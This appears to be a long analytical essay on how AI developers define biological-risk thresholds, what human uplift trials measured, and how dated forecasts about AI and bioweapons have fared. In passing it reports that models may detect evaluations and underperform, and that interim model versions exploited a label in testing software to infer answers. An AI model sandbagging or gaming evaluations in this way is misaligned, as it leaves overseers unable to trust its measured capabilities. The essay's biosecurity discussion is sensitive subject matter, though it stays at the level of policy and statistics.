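Anthropic gives no figure for CB-1. It says it uses "catastrophic" in its plain meaning, with existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems as examples, and that it addresses SB 53 in separate compliance documents. Google DeepMind previously used the phrase "mass casualty event" and now uses "severe scale", also without a number.

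A toxin attack that killed 60 people would exceed California's threshold for catastrophic risk but fall far below OpenAI's. It would probably not count as catastrophic under Anthropic's policy either, since Anthropic gives priority to biological agents that could cause a pandemic. A company could therefore say that its model poses no catastrophic risk by its own definition even though the model poses one under the law.

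California's law defines the harm precisely but not how much a model must contribute to it. It covers risks to which a model would "materially" contribute, and nobody has put a number on "materially". The law also sets no common level of capability at which companies must strengthen safeguards. Anterola and colleagues note that California can penalise developers only for failing to follow their own frameworks, which is harder to prove when a framework is vague.

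### What Anthropic concedes about its own wording

Anthropic has been unusually open about these problems. When it introduced the third version of its policy in February 2026, it wrote that preset capability levels had turned out "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". In its April documentation for Claude Opus 4.7, which Anterola and colleagues quote, it wrote of CB-1 that "it is hard to be confident regarding whether a model passes this threshold". Its February report gave three reasons for this uncertainty: it knows too little about who the attackers would be and how skilled they are, experts disagree about the importance of tacit knowledge, and it has to test models on harmless substitutes for the real tasks. Since 2025 it has handled the uncertainty by treating its strongest models as if they had crossed the relevant threshold.

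At the time, Anthropic's CB-2 threshold covered models that could "significantly help" threat actors, such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources, make and deploy exceptionally destructive weapons. Anthropic wrote that, taken "at face value", this wording meant that Opus 4.7 and "many models already" gave significant help to actors working on novel weapons. It called that a "very literal reading" that did not match the risks it was concerned about, and said it would probably revise the text.

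Anthropic had a point, because a model that summarises papers and corrects code significantly helps almost any scientific team, including one making weapons. A threshold that every good research assistant crosses is of little use. But outsiders have only the text to go by. In February Anthropic had judged that Opus 4.6 could not yet "provide uplift" to well-resourced actors producing novel weapons. That is hard to reconcile with its reference two months later to significant help from "many models", unless Anthropic meant more by "uplift" than by "help".

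The revision came on 26 May. It was the third version of the threshold in 14 months.

| In force | Help | Actor | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 to February 2026 | "Substantially uplift" weapons development, for example by speeding up existing processes | State programmes with moderate resources and expert teams | None |
| February to May 2026 | "Significantly help" | Threat actors, such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources | "Far beyond" COVID-19 |
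| Since 26 May 2026 | "Functionally substitute" for scarce, world-leading experts | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

Anthropic said that the revision would "better track the threat model of concern". According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the company described the change as a clarification rather than a substantive revision. It is more than a clarification, because the lower scale of harm makes the threshold easier to reach and the new standard of help makes it considerably harder. The text is also much more specific than before, with footnotes that give hundreds as an example of "a small number" of specialists and describe the resources a realistic team would have.

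Anthropic published its documentation for Claude Mythos 5 the following month. It judged that the model had not crossed CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also wrote that without safeguards Mythos 5 "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", and it treats the model as having reached CB-1.

Both statements can be true under the new wording, because a model can help a team significantly without replacing its most valuable member. Suppose a well-funded team has a 20% chance of producing a novel weapon if it recruits a world-leading specialist, and a 1% chance if it doesn't. A model that raises the 1% to 5% has made the team five times as likely to succeed, which is significant uplift by most standards. But the team is still a quarter as likely to succeed as it would be with the specialist, so the model has not replaced the specialist.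 Anthropic does not say how close the team's chance would have to get to the 20% it would have with the specialist.

The two statements would have been harder to reconcile under the earlier versions. Until February, the test was whether a model could "substantially uplift" a moderately resourced state programme, which sounds much like being able to "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". A critic could reasonably suspect that Anthropic changed the threshold just before a model reached it. In Anthropic's favour, it had announced in April that it would probably rewrite the threshold and had admitted that existing models already met the literal wording.

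Whether Mythos 5 crossed CB-2 also had limited practical consequences. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, Anthropic has committed to at least ASL-3 protections at both of its chemical and biological thresholds, so treating Mythos 5 as CB-1 already required them. Crossing CB-2 would mainly have obliged the company to extend such protections to more kinds of use and to recommend ways for policymakers to detect the most worrying threats early.

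### When the tests are no longer named in advance

Precise wording matters less if a company commits to a particular test. Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, relied on evaluations specified in advance. Anterola and colleagues contrast the 2026 policy with earlier versions on this point, but the policy's changelog dates the change to October 2024, when Anthropic began requiring an affirmative case that a model was far enough below a threshold. Since February 2026, the company has said that it cannot give "highly specific advance detail" about which evaluations will be decisive, and it recommends that developers make "a strong argument" for safety instead.

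Suppose a policy states that a model crosses the threshold when novices using it score at least five times as high as a control group. If they score six times as high, the model has crossed it, whatever the company thinks. If the policy instead requires the company to make a case, the same result is one piece of evidence among several. The company might argue, perhaps correctly, that every plan in the trial still contained a fatal error. But it would be choosing how to interpret the result after seeing it, which Popper meant to prevent by demanding that criteria be set beforehand.

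The change did not make the policy laxer in every respect. A model could pass a poor test and still be dangerous, whereas under the 2024 rule unresolved doubt counted against the company. Anthropic also continued to report numerical cutoffs alongside its results, such as the 2.8-fold limit in the planning trial. Anterola and colleagues describe another trial, in which experts using Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high as experts without it, just short of the limit of two that Anthropic had registered beforehand. The gap is too small to mean much, particularly as the result came without a margin of error, but readers can see how close the model came to the limit.

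The best argument for flexibility is that tests go out of date. In 2025 Anthropic treated a score above the expert average on the Virology Capabilities Test as a cause for concern. By February 2026 all the models it assessed had exceeded that average, including ones it considered safe under lighter protections, and it reported the scores only "to measure trend". A policy tied to that score would have required strict safeguards for models that gave little other cause for concern. Fixed tests can also miss dangers their designers did not foresee. Anterola and colleagues add that recent models increasingly detect when they are being tested and may underperform, which is another reason not to rely on a single familiar test.

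Anthropic also found it awkward to keep to a fixed list. In a review of its first year under the policy, it reported replacing some placeholder tasks for testing autonomy with an assessment it considered stronger. On one reading of its rules, it should have amended the policy first. A company in that position has to either run a worse test or appear to break a promise.

Flexible thresholds mean that outsiders can no longer tell whether a model has crossed the line by reading the policy and looking up a score. Anterola and colleagues fear that companies with weak or unverifiable triggers will put pressure on competitors to match them. They tried to derive a common biological threshold from expected harm, but found too little evidence to support a number. Anthropic acknowledges that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may be "very different from another's", and thinks that third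 parties should eventually decide which arguments are adequate. For now, its policy requires outside review only when a heavily redacted risk report covers models that have crossed the threshold for automating AI research. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in its oversight, can also ask for a review. A borderline judgement on CB-2 does not by itself trigger one.

Companies could update their tests and still commit to them in advance. They could publish the test and cutoff before assessing each model, and change them only between models. When they changed a test or definition, they could apply the old and new versions to the same model and publish both results. Readers could then tell whether a different verdict came from a change in the model or in the test or definition.

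## How measured uplift depends on the definition

Researchers who have tested whether AI helps people with biology have reported results ranging from no uplift to a fourfold improvement. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in whom they tested, what they compared the models with and what they counted as success.

### Plans on paper

The first two controlled comparisons, both from January 2024, measured the quality of written plans. RAND gave small teams seven weeks to plan a biological attack in a fictional scenario. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had one of two LLMs. Experts scored the plans for feasibility. Teams using one model scored slightly lower than the internet-only teams and teams using the other scored slightly higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. Every plan had serious flaws, so the exercise could not show whether an LLM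 would improve a nearly workable plan.

OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, gave them all internet access and half of each group GPT-4 as well, and scored the accuracy of their answers out of ten. Average scores were 0.88 points higher with GPT-4 among the experts and 0.25 points higher among the students. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the results are weak evidence that GPT-4 helps experts more than students.

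In Anthropic's planning trial, people using Claude Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as the internet-only group. Anthropic treats this result as an update to RAND's null result because models had improved so much since late 2023. The newer model is a plausible reason for the higher ratio, but not the only one, because Anthropic also gave its participants two days and used a different scoring guide.

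In Anthropic's protocol-writing trials, experts with Claude scored 1.82 and 1.97 times as high as experts without it, both under the company's limit of two. This ratio depends heavily on the control group's score. In a later trial, biologists with doctorates averaged 64% with Claude Mythos Preview and 37% with the internet alone. The gain of 27 percentage points was statistically significant, but the ratio was only 1.73. If the control group had scored 20%, the same gain would have given a ratio of 2.35.

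Measured uplift can disappear when the comparison changes. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a small trial in which novices wrote a plan using either Beam or another company's model, Kimi K3. Reflection wanted to know how much risk Beam would add when Kimi K3 was already available. Suppose that novices score 20 with the internet, 50 with Kimi K3 and 52 with Beam. Beam's uplift is then 4% over Kimi K3 and 160% over the internet. The trial found no statistically significant difference between the two models, and even a precise finding of zero would not show how much either model helps compared with the internet.

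### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports Active Site's trial of whether people could do the laboratory work itself. The 153 participants had at most two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models of mid-2025, without the usual safety filters. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, with no instructor, to attempt five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

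The preregistered main measure was completion of all three core tasks. Four people in the LLM group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed them. Yet the LLM group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps and succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. Anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones, so the step comparisons largely count the same people again, and the lead at 21 steps is weaker evidence than it appears. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a plain-language summary, reports both the lack of a significant advantage and "a positive trend".

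### Three readings of one trial

These data can support the claims that AI gave no uplift, that it gave perhaps 40% uplift, and that a doubling remains possible.

"No uplift" refers to the main measure, completion of the core tasks. The LLM group's completion rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only nine of the 153 participants succeeded, and two more successes in the LLM group would have put it ahead. It is more accurate to say that the researchers detected no uplift on this measure.

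The figure of "perhaps 40%" comes from a statistical model that Hong and colleagues applied afterwards because so few people had finished. The model pools all five tasks, including easier ones at which many people succeeded. It estimates that an LLM makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. This estimate is weaker evidence than a result on a measure chosen in advance.

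The 40% is also a relative gain, so the number of extra successes depends on the baseline. About 55% of the internet group succeeded at growing cells, and multiplying that by 1.42 gives 79%. Multiplying the 6.6% who completed the core tasks by 1.42 gives 9.4%, or fewer than three extra successes per 100 people. The statistical model's estimate for the three core tasks is 1.32, well below the near-tripling that cubing 1.42 would give, presumably in part because people who succeed at one task tend to succeed at the others.

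The claim that the trial "cannot exclude a doubling" reflects the width of its intervals. On the main measure, the interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with an LLM cutting completion by three-quarters or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues calculate that a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of finishing. The claim is true, but it gives no reason to think that a doubling happened, since a smaller trial would exclude even less.

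Measured uplift on a single task can also depend on which participants are counted. Among everyone who entered the trial, 69% of the LLM group and 55% of the internet group succeeded at growing cells, a difference that narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, the rates were 80% and 62.5%, which meets the threshold. The comparison of everyone is more reliable, because people who drop out of one group may differ from those who drop out of the other. Comparing the groups on several tasks also makes it more likely that one result will be barely significant by chance.

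The trial did refute two earlier estimates of how many people in the LLM group would complete the core tasks. The researchers had assumed about 40% when they planned the trial, and outside forecasters had predicted 27%. If the true rate were 27%, four or fewer successes among 77 people would occur less than once in a million trials. Given the pooled estimate, a fivefold gain on a typical task is also very unlikely for these models and users.

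METR (2026), which presents lessons from one of the trial's researchers, reports that several people lowered their estimates of current risk somewhat after seeing the results. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters' estimates of biological risk converged after they saw the results and one another's forecasts. They thought a fivefold uplift in a repeat of the trial would accompany only a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

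### Wrong advice and missing skill

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, give an alternative to the apparent explanation for the low completion rates, which is that tacit knowledge is the barrier. With colleagues at SecureBio and RAND, they went back to the participants' notebooks and chat transcripts and looked closely at one core task. The task began with choosing materials, which people could do entirely on a computer.

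Hong and colleagues counted 56 of the 60 LLM users who reached this step as choosing correctly because they requested the right items, though many also requested wrong ones. According to the notebooks, only 29 used the right materials and method in their last attempt. Of the 60, 12 completed the task, so the success rate at the hands-on stage could be as high as 41% (12 of 29) rather than 21% (12 of 56). About half of these participants would have failed regardless of their manual skill, and the models had often given them bad advice.

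The 41% could overestimate how well everyone else would do, since people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues add that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes. They expect that future trials could find more uplift, a prediction that only a new trial with people can test.

The cell-growing results also suggest that people don't always need a mentor to acquire tacit knowledge. Hong and colleagues had expected this task to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group succeeded without one. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM, so people may be able to learn some hands-on skills by watching.

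### Tasks that are too easy

A trial can miss uplift when almost all participants fail, as in Active Site's trial, or when almost all succeed. In 2024 Anthropic ran a laboratory pilot with eight people and saw no sign of uplift, but the internet-only participants did surprisingly well at the basic tasks, which left little room for Claude to help.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States in which the measured uplift also depended on how success was defined. Ten employees who had never worked in a wet lab attempted a three-day task with harmless bacteria, five using OpenAI's o1 model and the internet and five using the internet alone. Three people with o1 and one without it finished on the first attempt, a ratio of 3. After a second attempt,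 the totals were four and three, a ratio of 1.33. A final chemical check confirmed the intended product for three people with o1 and two without it, a ratio of 1.5.

Whether AI tripled success or raised it by a third thus depends on how many attempts an attacker gets. With ten people, neither figure is reliable. If o1 had made no difference, chance would still produce a first-attempt gap at least this large in o1's favour about a quarter of the time. Staff also helped people who got stuck, which an attacker working alone could not count on.

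Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that studies of this kind should record how people use AI instead of seeking statistical significance. Watching people can reveal why advice fails. In an earlier version of the exercise, for example, ChatGPT kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. But measuring how often advice fails, or how much it helps overall, still requires a larger trial.

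### Four times as accurate

The largest estimate of novice uplift comes from a study of computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices hard problems from eight sets of biology tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. They report that novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). A September 2026 review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, repeats the figure and infers that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for laboratory work.

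The 4.16 appears to be an odds ratio, since the interval around it is for an odds ratio. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so an accuracy of 5% means odds of 5 to 95, or about 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives about 0.22, which corresponds to an accuracy of 18%. This fits the rise from about 5% to over 17% that Zhang and colleagues report. The LLM users were therefore about three and a half times as accurate, but still got more than four-fifths of the answers wrong.

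"Novice" also covers two different groups here. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered the written questions, while 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds and programming experience did the longer computing tasks.

LLM users did better than the internet group on seven of the eight sets. The exception was a long virology exercise, on which LLM users scored 53% and the internet group 58%. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, and they suspect this removed the LLM users' advantage in finding it. If so, the result illustrates the substitution principle, which holds that uplift is smaller when the alternative is better. But the exercise is weak evidence either way, because part of the instructions was missing and the models refused some requests.

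A model's ability is also a poor guide to how well a novice will do with its help. On one molecular biology test, which involved no laboratory work, the best model working alone scored 49%, while novices with access to LLMs scored 25%.

### Why a low score says more than a high one

One of the eight sets was the Virology Capabilities Test, SecureBio's collection of troubleshooting problems. Each question has four to ten statements, and an answer is correct only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. Someone who tossed a coin for each statement would get a four-statement question right once in 16 tries and a ten-statement question once in 1,024.

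This strict marking explains why expert virologists averaged only 22%. The novices in Zhang and colleagues' study scored 5% with the internet and 28% with LLMs, so it is fair to say that AI lifted novices above experts on this test. But the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and no LLM. The result also doesn't show that the novices could do an expert's job.

Ho and Berg point out that a low score on such a test is reassuring, but a high score is ambiguous. The model may be dangerous, the test may leave out the hardest parts of the work, or beginners may not know what to ask.

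Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model would give novices dangerous help. A dangerous model would pass the test 95% of the time, and a harmless one would pass 50% of the time. Failing the test lowers the chance that the model is dangerous to about 2%, while passing raises it only to 32%. If harmless models improve until they also pass 95% of the time, passing leaves the chance at 20%.

Leading models now beat experts on most of the quick tests. METR proposes large trials with people about every six months to check what the results of those tests mean. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, less than the $2.9 million METR gives for one leading set of test questions, but AI companies released four new leading models while the trial was running.

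Wet-lab trials have roughly the opposite asymmetry. If many novices completed the work with an LLM and few did without one, that would be strong evidence that the LLM helped. If novices with an LLM failed, the result would be more ambiguous, because they may have used the model badly. In Active Site's trial, 40% of the LLM group never uploaded a picture, although the models could examine images of their experiments. But people who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, so lack of use may not explain the failures.

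### Whose uplift matters

Anterola and colleagues break expected harm into the number of attempts, the chance that each succeeds, and the harm a success would cause. The trials measure something related to the chance of success, and only for the kind of person they recruit. Researchers therefore disagree about whether to study novices or experts.

The case for studying novices rests on their number. Suppose that one American in a million would carry out a mass attack if able to. That would be about 300 people in the whole population, but an average of only 0.2 among 200,000 biologists with doctorates. For experts to pose as much danger as novices, each willing expert would have to be 1,500 times as likely to succeed as each willing novice. This could be true, since an expert would need only a 1.5% chance of success if a novice's chance were one in 100,000. No trial has measured either chance,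 and experts may be more or less willing to attack than others.

One reason to study experts is that they should benefit from a better model sooner than novices, because they know what to ask and can recognise a wrong answer. If companies wait for novices to succeed in a trial, trained people may already have had dangerous help for some time. But useful research tools help experts with almost everything, so a trial would have to show that a model removes an obstacle that would otherwise stop them.

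Existing trials can't settle the dispute. Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior experience changed how much LLMs helped people grow cells, but all their participants were near beginner level. Half of them came from biological fields, so the trial's "novices" were not typical members of the public. Anthropic's experts improved their written protocols, but nobody tested whether they could carry them out. None of the laboratory trials described here recruited experienced biologists.

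METR wants researchers to start piloting expert trials now, but it concedes that experts are harder to recruit and that success is harder to define for novel work. Experts also vary a great deal, so two small groups could perform differently even if neither used a model. One remedy is to have each expert do one task with an LLM and a comparable task without it, in random order. Each expert then serves as their own control, but this works only if the two tasks are equally hard and the first does not teach people how to do the second.

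The table sets out what each study measured, and for whom.

| Study | Person | Baseline | Outcome | Did AI give uplift? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | Small teams of mixed experience | Internet | Feasibility of an attack plan | No significant difference |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 biologists with doctorates, 50 students | Internet | Accuracy out of ten | Up 0.88 and 0.25 points, neither significant |
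| Anthropic, planning trial, 2025 | Groups of eight to ten people | Internet | Score for an acquisition plan | 2.53 times with Opus 4 |
| Anthropic, protocol trials | Experts | No model | Score for a written protocol | 1.82 and 1.97 times, below the limit of 2 |
| Anthropic, laboratory pilot, 2024 | Eight people | Internet | Basic laboratory tasks | None seen; both groups did well |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | Ten people new to wet labs | Internet | Harmless task with bacteria | 3 against 1 at first, 4 against 3 after two attempts |
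| Hong and colleagues, main measure | 153 people with little laboratory experience | Internet | Three core laboratory tasks | None detected: 5.2% against 6.6% |
| Hong and colleagues, pooled estimate | The same people | Internet | A typical laboratory task | Perhaps 1.42 times (0.74 to 2.62) |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices, most with technical backgrounds | Internet | Biology problems on a computer | Yes: from about 5% to over 17% |
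| *Beam Model Technical Report* | Novices | Another AI model | A written plan | No significant result |

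## How dated claims have fared since 2023

Most warnings about AI and biological weapons have no deadline. A few do, and the best known is the one Amodei gave the US Senate in July 2023. Its deadline has passed, and the warning now looks largely right if read as a claim about models, undecided if read as a claim about people, and unfulfilled if read as a claim about events.

### The forecast of July 2023

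In his *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), Amodei told senators that some steps in misusing biology required knowledge that people could not find on Google or in textbooks. He said the models of the time could supply part of it, but "incompletely and unreliably". He saw a "substantial risk" that, "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place", systems "two to three years" away would be able to "fill in all the missing pieces".

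Anthropic's *Frontier Threats Red Teaming for AI Safety*, a blog post from the same month, was about risks rather than abilities. The company wrote that, "if unmitigated", these risks might be "actualized in the next two to three years, rather than five or more". Both windows closed in July 2026. An attack in the fourth year would fit neither "two to three years" nor "five or more".

Amodei called his extrapolation "straightforward". He estimated the power of an AI system by multiplying the number of chips that train it (growing two- to fivefold a year), their speed (doubling every one to two years) and the efficiency of the algorithms (doubling every year). Together these imply that power grows 5.7- to 20-fold a year, or between 32-fold in two years and 8,000-fold in three. He did not say what knowledge was missing or how much growth it would take to supply it, though he offered senators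 a private briefing. He therefore gave a deadline but no public test of whether the forecast had come true. In *Propaganda or Science*, 1a3orn complained that readers could not tell how confident Anthropic was about the future.

Other people's summaries changed Amodei's claim. IBJ's *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons* reported that Amodei feared AI-made viruses and other weapons "in as little as two years". It kept only the early end of the window and dropped the condition, as did Ball's summary in Hyperdimensional. At the hearing, Amodei himself emphasized people, saying AI could "empower a much larger set of actors to misuse biology", according to *Partial transcript of recent Senate hearing discussing AI*.

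### Three verdicts on one forecast

As a claim about models, the forecast looks largely right. OpenAI's o3 outscored most expert virologists on troubleshooting questions by spring 2025, before the window opened. Anthropic later judged that Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed its threshold for known weapons. In 2026 SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with the biological content filters off, which roughly meets Amodei's condition. According to OpenAI, SecureBio concluded that the model could give "substantial uplift to some actors", including laboratory experts with little computing experience, though it had important limitations in judgement.

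"All the missing pieces" is a demanding standard, however. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 43.5% on a test of finding errors in published laboratory protocols, below OpenAI's cutoff of 54%. Without a list of the pieces, nobody outside Anthropic can say how many are still missing. How much credit Amodei deserves also depends on what he meant by "substantial risk". If the forecast came true, a stated probability of 70% would get a Brier score of 0.09 and one of 30% would get 0.49, where lower is better.

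The forecast is still undecided as a claim about what people can do. Active Site's trial used models from mid-2025, the start of the forecast window, without their usual safety filters, so its result bears directly on the "unmitigated" case. The trial detected no uplift but could not rule out a doubling. It also tested near-beginners, whereas Amodei was talking about the whole "range of actors" who could carry out a large-scale attack.

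Read as a claim about events, the forecast has not come true. Transformer reported in February 2026 that no AI-enabled biological attack had happened. In September, two months after the forecast's window closed, Anthropic published five cases of suspected misuse. According to Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, Anthropic took these cases as evidence "not of the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude".

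The warnings have not come true, but that does not refute them. Anthropic wrote that the risks "may" materialise, and only if nobody mitigated them. The largest developers did add safeguards, but others released models with few or none, so that condition was only partly met. The testimony did not forecast an attack. Supporters who cite test scores and critics who cite the lack of attacks are therefore judging different claims, and both may be right.

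### Eighteen months on the cusp

OpenAI's forecasts are harder to grade because they set no deadline. The *Deep research system card*, from February 2025, rated a new web-research tool as a medium biological risk. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, and that it expected them to gain that ability "in the near future".

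In June 2025, Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* quoted OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, as expecting "some of the successors of our o3" to reach the High level. He gave no date. The following month, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High. Judged by that label, Heidecke was right within weeks, but OpenAI assigns the label itself and said at the time that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model had the ability the High level describes.

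By December OpenAI had treated at least four launches as High, yet it wrote, in discussing GPT-5.2, that its models "remain on the cusp". These positions are consistent because treating a model as High is a decision about safeguards, while "on the cusp" is an estimate of what the models can do.

OpenAI's phrase "on the cusp" is still a poor forecast because OpenAI gave no probability. If it had meant an even chance that each new model would cross the threshold, the probability of four launches in a row without a crossing would be about 6%, assuming the chances were independent. Such a run would have been evidence that the models had been further from the threshold than OpenAI believed. As written, the phrase could describe the models of February and December equally well.

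The threshold also changed between February and December, from help in creating "known biological threats" to help in creating "severe biological harm". The second is harder to reach, because someone might produce a dangerous agent and fail to hurt many people with it. A model could therefore have crossed the February threshold by December and still have been on the cusp of the new one.

The consequences of crossing the High threshold also changed. Under the rules in force in February, OpenAI could release a model only if it rated medium or below with safeguards in place. By July, it was launching a system that it treated as High, with extra safeguards. The label had become less of an obstacle to release, which may be part of the reason OpenAI began to use it before it had firm evidence.

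OpenAI's statements in 2026 leave it unclear whether a model has crossed the company's threshold for High biological capability. In June, the *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) stated that the biological test results for a model built for life scientists "met our threshold for High capability". But in September, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) said OpenAI was again treating its flagship model as High "precautionarily". Astra had exceeded the cutoffs on three of four tests, but OpenAI thought two of the three might be too easy for current models, and added that laboratory trials "may ultimately change this conclusion".

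### The record so far

Some newer forecasts are just as hard to grade. Bettelheim and Owens report that the Institute for Security and Technology surveyed more than 100 national security experts in September 2026, and 70% believed that AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will do so within two to three years. Amodei chose the same interval in 2023, but the survey statement combines a claim about the present with a forecast. If most of the 70% think the increase has already happened, the 2029 deadline has little bearing on the result. Each of them might also think the statement only slightly more likely to be true than false, so the 70% figure is not the experts' estimate of its probability.

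Sceptics have made few dated claims, and the clearest is still the one Lentzos and colleagues made in 2024. In early 2024, Ball doubted that LLMs would add much to what is already on the internet. That claim had no deadline, but trials have since tested it.

| Claim | Deadline | Model ability | What people can do | Events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, July 2023: AI may "fill in all the missing pieces" | July 2026 | Largely right; "all" is unproven | Undecided | No forecast |
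| Anthropic, July 2023: risks may be "actualized" | July 2026 | Largely right | Undecided | Unfulfilled; condition only partly met |
| Hyperdimensional, early 2024: LLMs alone probably add little to the internet | None | Overtaken | Wrong for computer tasks; not refuted for novices in the laboratory | No forecast |
| Lentzos and colleagues, 2024: no likely increase in use | "Next few years" | No forecast | No forecast | Holding so far |
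| OpenAI, February 2025: models will cross the novice threshold | "Near future" | Right on most of OpenAI's tests by 2026 | Undecided | No forecast |
| Axios, June 2025: some successors of o3 will reach High | None | Label applied within weeks; ability unconfirmed then | Undecided | No forecast |
| Amodei, January 2026: serious risk of a major attack | "A few years" | No separate forecast | No separate forecast | Open |
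| Survey in Bettelheim and Owens, September 2026 | September 2029 | Open | Open | No forecast |

Claims about models have proved correct most often, partly because models improve quickly and developers test them frequently. Most claims about people remain undecided because the trials are few, small and soon out of date.

### When a changed test is a moved goalpost

Each side accuses the other of moving the goalposts, that is, of changing the test for a claim after an unwelcome result in order to protect the claim. Changing a test after seeing the result does not by itself prove bad faith, because people often discover that a test is uninformative only by running it.

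Revising a test is legitimate if the reason for the change would apply whatever the result had been. A broken thermometer's reading is not evidence either way, so a doctor can disregard it whether or not it shows a fever. A doctor who calls the thermometer broken only when it shows a fever is changing the standard to suit the result. Someone revising a test fairly also keeps the old result on record and specifies the new test before running it.

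These rules matter because a free choice of tests can make almost any claim look good. If three independent tests are no better than coin tosses, a claim will still pass at least one of them 87.5% of the time, and its supporters can cite a pass.

OpenAI's documents from 2025 and 2026 contain several changes of this kind. The company compared GPT-5.2's score on virology troubleshooting with an expert baseline of 22.1%, but by GPT-5.6 it was using a cutoff of 31%. Astra scored about 56%, above both. For two biological design tests that concern the higher Critical level, OpenAI used cutoffs of 50% and 80% in June 2026, then 30% and 90% for GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6% and 13.7%, far below both the old and new cutoffs. None of these changes affected a verdict, and readers can check this because OpenAI published the numbers.

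The test of finding errors in protocols is a closer case. In December 2025 OpenAI gave two expert baselines for it, 42% and 54%, and reported that every model fell short of both. GPT-5.6 Sol later scored 43.5%. OpenAI used 54% as the cutoff and counted three of its four tests as exceeded. With 42% as the cutoff, it would have counted all four. There is no sign that OpenAI chose the higher figure to suit the score, and it treated the model as High anyway. But a reader of the December document could not have known how OpenAI would count a score between the two baselines.

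OpenAI appears to have had a legitimate reason to retire one of the design tests. It found in the transcripts that some interim versions of its model had used a label in the testing software to work out how many correct answers each question had. That flaw would make any score on the test unreliable. OpenAI reported Astra's score of zero on the old test along with its results on the replacements, which all fell short of the cutoffs. It called the new cutoffs preliminary and said it expected to change them, so later changes will need the same check for legitimacy.

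OpenAI is considering retiring two of the tests that put Astra above the High cutoffs. Models may have become too good at them for the scores to mean much, which is a fair reason to stop using them. But if OpenAI then removed the High label because there were fewer worrying results, it would be changing its standard after seeing the results. A laboratory trial would be a better reason to remove the label. OpenAI said in June 2025 that it was investing in such trials, with novices working on harmless substitute tasks, but it has not yet said which result would lead it to remove the label.

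### From quizzes to trials

Written quizzes had become uninformative, so developers had good reason to replace them with harder tests. According to Transformer, the leading models were already getting near-perfect scores on common quizzes in 2023, when Anthropic itself described the added danger as probably small. The most common charge against developers is nevertheless that they switched tests when it suited them.

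In a July 2023 post, Anthropic also described a better test, which measures how much LLMs speed people up compared with a search engine. Anthropic called this "a very important experiment to repeatedly run" and wanted to repeat it on future models. It has partly done so, though it now runs its longest planning trial only on weaker models.

Developers would be changing their standard of evidence if they treated a high quiz score as alarming and then dismissed a disappointing trial as out of date. Pointing out that newer models are stronger is a reasonable response to Active Site's result, because it gives a reason to run another trial, but it doesn't justify keeping the old estimate for the models the trial tested.

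### From search engines to materials

The matching charge against sceptics is that they first said chatbots were no better than a search engine, then argued that the obstacle was hands-on skill when models began to beat experts, and now say the real obstacle is getting materials. Transformer describes the search-engine argument as the basis of early scepticism. By September 2026, Bellamy was listing materials and equipment as well as technical knowledge among the real obstacles.

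The charge that sceptics retreat to a new barrier whenever an old one weakens is mostly unfair to the best-known of them. In 2023 1a3orn asked for evidence that LLMs help more than the internet does, but said in the same review that the main obstacle might instead be getting synthetic DNA, growing a large quantity of material, or testing it. Ball made a similar argument about search engines in early 2024, and in the same article also pointed to equipment, know-how and experiments. Neither added the later barriers after the first one weakened. The apparent retreat comes from critics arranging different people's arguments by date and treating them as one person's.

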